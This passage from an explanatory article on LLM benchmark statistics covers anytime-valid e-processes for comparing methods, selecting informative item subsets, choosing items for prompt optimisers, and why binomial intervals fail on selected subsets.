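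To allow unlimited looks at the results, statisticians use an e-process, which works like a gambler's bankroll. The evaluator starts with $1 and bets at even odds on which method the next discordant item will favour. If the methods are equally accurate, each discordant item is a fair coin toss, and no betting strategy makes a profit on average. Ville's inequality (1939) then caps the chance that the bankroll ever reaches $20 at 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the bankroll after every item and declare a difference as soon as it reaches $20, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

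Suppose the gambler always stakes 60% of the bankroll on method A. Each item that favours A multiplies the bankroll by 1.6, and each item that favours B multiplies it by 0.4. After a split of 9 to 1, the bankroll is 1.6⁹ × 0.4 = $27.50, which is enough. But that strategy happens to suit the data, and the evaluator has to choose one beforehand. Kotawala spreads the initial dollar evenly over 98 strategies, each based on a different guess θ about how often a discordant item favours A. With b items for A and c for B, the bankroll is the average over θ of

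θᵇ(1 − θ)ᶜ / 0.5ᵇ⁺ᶜ

For the same 9–1 split, this gives about $9.50, which is below the threshold, although McNemar's exact p-value is 0.02. If every discordant item favours A, eight items are enough, compared with six for the exact test.

According to Kotawala, using a threshold that is valid each time the results are checked multiplies the required number of items by about 2.15 at the size of MMLU-Pro (12,032 items). The median saving from pairing is also 2.15, but only by coincidence. In simulations based on two pairs of real models, the e-process used on average 1.84 to 2.32 times as many items before stopping as a fixed-size test would need. The false-positive rates were 3.5% and 4.3%.

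One more MMLU-Pro comparison, between the fifth- and sixth-placed models, becomes unresolved under this rule. Kotawala writes that the data for this pair fail to cross the stricter threshold, but this appears to be a mistake, because the discordant items split 1,680 to 1,454 and the formula gives about $79 for that split. The only requirement the pair misses is the roughly 12,400 items needed for 80% power.

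An e-process can still need fewer items than a fixed test when the true difference is much larger than the one the evaluator planned for. If two methods disagree on 20% of items, a fixed test needs 621 items to detect a 5-point difference. Suppose the e-process needs twice as many items as a fixed test planned for the true difference. It then stops after about 300 items if the true difference is 10 points, but after about 1,240 if it is 5. The two designs need the same number of items when the true difference is around 7 points. With a fixed budget of 100 or 200 items, a single planned test is usually better.

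E-processes also let the evaluator choose the next items based on earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses this to search for a model's weaknesses. The evaluator can also multiply e-values from successive batches of items. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) notes that p-values lack this property.

### Choosing informative items

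Many benchmark items are redundant because nearly every model gets them right or they give the same information as other items. Several methods use the item-level results of earlier models to find a small subset that predicts the full score. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), which made the idea popular, describes each item by how models of different ability perform on it, groups similar items, picks one from each group, and weights each pick by the size of its group. On MMLU, random sampling needed more than 400 items to match 100 chosen ones.

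That comparison divided the models at random, so the tested models resembled the ones used to choose the items. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) also tested less similar models in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. Their own method selects items that are closely related to the full score but not to one another, then predicts the full score by regression. Using results from 30 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, they selected 10% of each benchmark's items. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points.

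| Tested models | Their method | tinyBenchmarks method | Random sample | Random sample plus predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the 30 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| From a new model family | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Top 30%, items chosen with the bottom half | 11.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

For similar models, the chosen items are as precise as a random sample more than three times as large, but for much stronger models, their error is three times that of a random sample of the same size. The chosen items also put about 24% of pairs of strong models in the wrong order, compared with 12% for random items. This is probably because the method tends to choose items of medium difficulty, and a much stronger model gets nearly all of them right.

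In the compromise described in the last column, the evaluator scores a random sample, uses earlier models' results to predict the remaining items, and corrects the predictions by their average error on the sample. This method gained less for similar models but did not fail for stronger ones.

In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, chosen subsets had less of an advantage even when the tested models resembled those used to choose the items. Over 44 text benchmarks and six subset sizes, random samples had an average error of 3.5 points. Of three methods that choose items by clustering, only ZipBench did better, with 3.2 points, while tinyBenchmarks had 3.7 and Anchor Points 6.5. The study used only five models to choose the items, compared with 30 in the leaderboard study, and its tests show that these methods improve with more models. When the tested models were newer, from other families or in a different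 score range, every method that learned from past results had a larger average error than random sampling.

*Putting HUMANS first* (2026) found something similar for models that process audio. It used 12 models to select items and 6 others to test the selections. Scores on random samples of 200 items had a correlation of 0.96 with full benchmark scores, and random sampling outperformed several selection methods. *Scales++* (2025) calls it a "fragile assumption" that future models will fail on the same items as earlier ones, and instead selects items by the mental skills they require.

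*Random Is Almost Enough?* proposes a smaller change called BestRand. The method draws 128 random subsets from a pool four times the size of the final sample, then keeps the one on which five cheap models score closest to their average over the pool. This lowered the average error on text benchmarks from 3.5 to 2.9 points and beat random sampling in all the tests with unfamiliar models. A sample of 100 items requires 2,000 answers from the cheap models.

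BestRand works mainly by avoiding samples that are unusually easy or hard for all models. Such samples matter much less in a paired comparison, so the gain when comparing A with B would probably be smaller than in these figures.

None of these studies tested whether a subset of items chosen using models' past results preserves the score difference between two prompting methods on one model. The large gains from chain-of-thought with text-davinci-003 suggest that it can change which items are hard for a model as much as switching to a stronger model does. Evaluators who use such a subset should first check it on pairs of prompts whose scores on the full test set are already known.

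### Choosing items for a prompt optimiser

A prompt optimiser needs items that lead it to a good prompt, even if they misstate the prompt's accuracy. Nian and colleagues chose items for this purpose with submodular functions, which have diminishing returns: an item adds less to a large set than to a smaller set within it. Their coverage function is

F(S) = Σ_j max_{i in S} similarity(i, j)

F adds up each pool item's similarity to the closest item in the subset S. The program starts with an empty subset and repeatedly adds the item that raises F most. This procedure is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the highest possible F.

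They also tried choosing the items on which the model was least confident, measured either by the probability it gave to the right answer or by the confidence it stated. A fourth version combined coverage with low confidence. The small subsets had 75 items for GSM8K and MATH and 20 for GPQA. The large ones had 262 and 40, respectively. The table gives the final prompts' average test score on the three benchmarks. The starting prompt scored 62.0%.

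| How the items were chosen | Small subsets | Large subsets |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 65.7% | 66.3% |
| Coverage | 65.8% | 63.3% |
| Low probability of the right answer | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Low stated confidence | 67.3% | 67.9% |
| Coverage and low confidence | 67.8% | 66.4% |
| Anchor Points | 65.6% | 68.0% |

The evidence for any one of these methods is weak. Nian and colleagues ran each experiment only twice, with one optimiser and one model to answer the questions. No method is best in both columns, and coverage alone did worse than random items on the large subsets. On small subsets, the combined method had its biggest advantage on GPQA, where it scored 37.4% against 34.3%, a difference of 6 questions out of 198. The GPQA test also included the questions used for optimisation.

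### Why a binomial interval fails on a chosen subset

The binomial formula assumes that each item is a random draw from the benchmark, which isn't true of items chosen by a selection program. The program may pick the same items every time, and the method's accuracy on them can differ from p by an amount that the formula doesn't include.

Suppose a program chooses 100 medium items from the benchmark in the stratified example because they separate methods best. Methods A and B would score about 76% and 60%, a gap of 16 points, twice the true 8. The Wilson interval for method B would run from 50% to 69% and miss its true accuracy of 70%. With 300 medium items, the interval would narrow to between 54% and 65%, and its upper end would fall further below 70%.

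Weights or a regression can correct for the choice of items, but the remaining error depends on how closely the new method resembles the methods used to fit the correction. An evaluator can estimate that error only from models or prompts that have answered the full benchmark. In the leaderboard study, an evaluator who tested models similar to those used for fitting would have measured an error of 1.9 points, but the error on stronger models was 11.4 points.

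A chosen subset is therefore safer for picking a prompt than for reporting that prompt's accuracy. On GSM8K and MATH, Nian and colleagues optimised prompts on training items and scored the final prompts on a separate test set.
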